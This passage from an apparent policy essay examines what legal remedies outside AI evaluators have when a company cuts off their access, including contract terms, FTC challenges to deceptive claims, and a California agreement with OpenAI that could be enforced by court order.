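An evaluator locked out by an AI company in breach of contract would find it hard to win much in court. Judges normally award money for a broken contract, and an evaluator that takes no payment would struggle to prove a financial loss. Judges also rarely force two organisations to keep working closely together. The public can't sue unless the contract was meant to give it that right. The company has better remedies, because an evaluator that leaks a trade secret could face an injunction and damages.

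A better-drafted contract could narrow the difference by requiring notice before the company ends access, sending disputes to a quick independent arbitrator, and making the company pay a set sum for each unjustified refusal. A company's public promises may also have legal force. If a developer advertised that evaluators had employee-like access when they did not, the FTC or a state could challenge the claim as deceptive, but would have to show that it was likely to mislead people in a way that mattered to them.

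A promise made to a government is stronger still. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California in 2025, when Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared its restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, says the agreement included commitments on security and an internal committee to review each model. The state could ask for access for evaluators in a settlement of the new lawsuit. If the judge made those terms part of a court order, OpenAI would risk contempt of court by turning an evaluator away.
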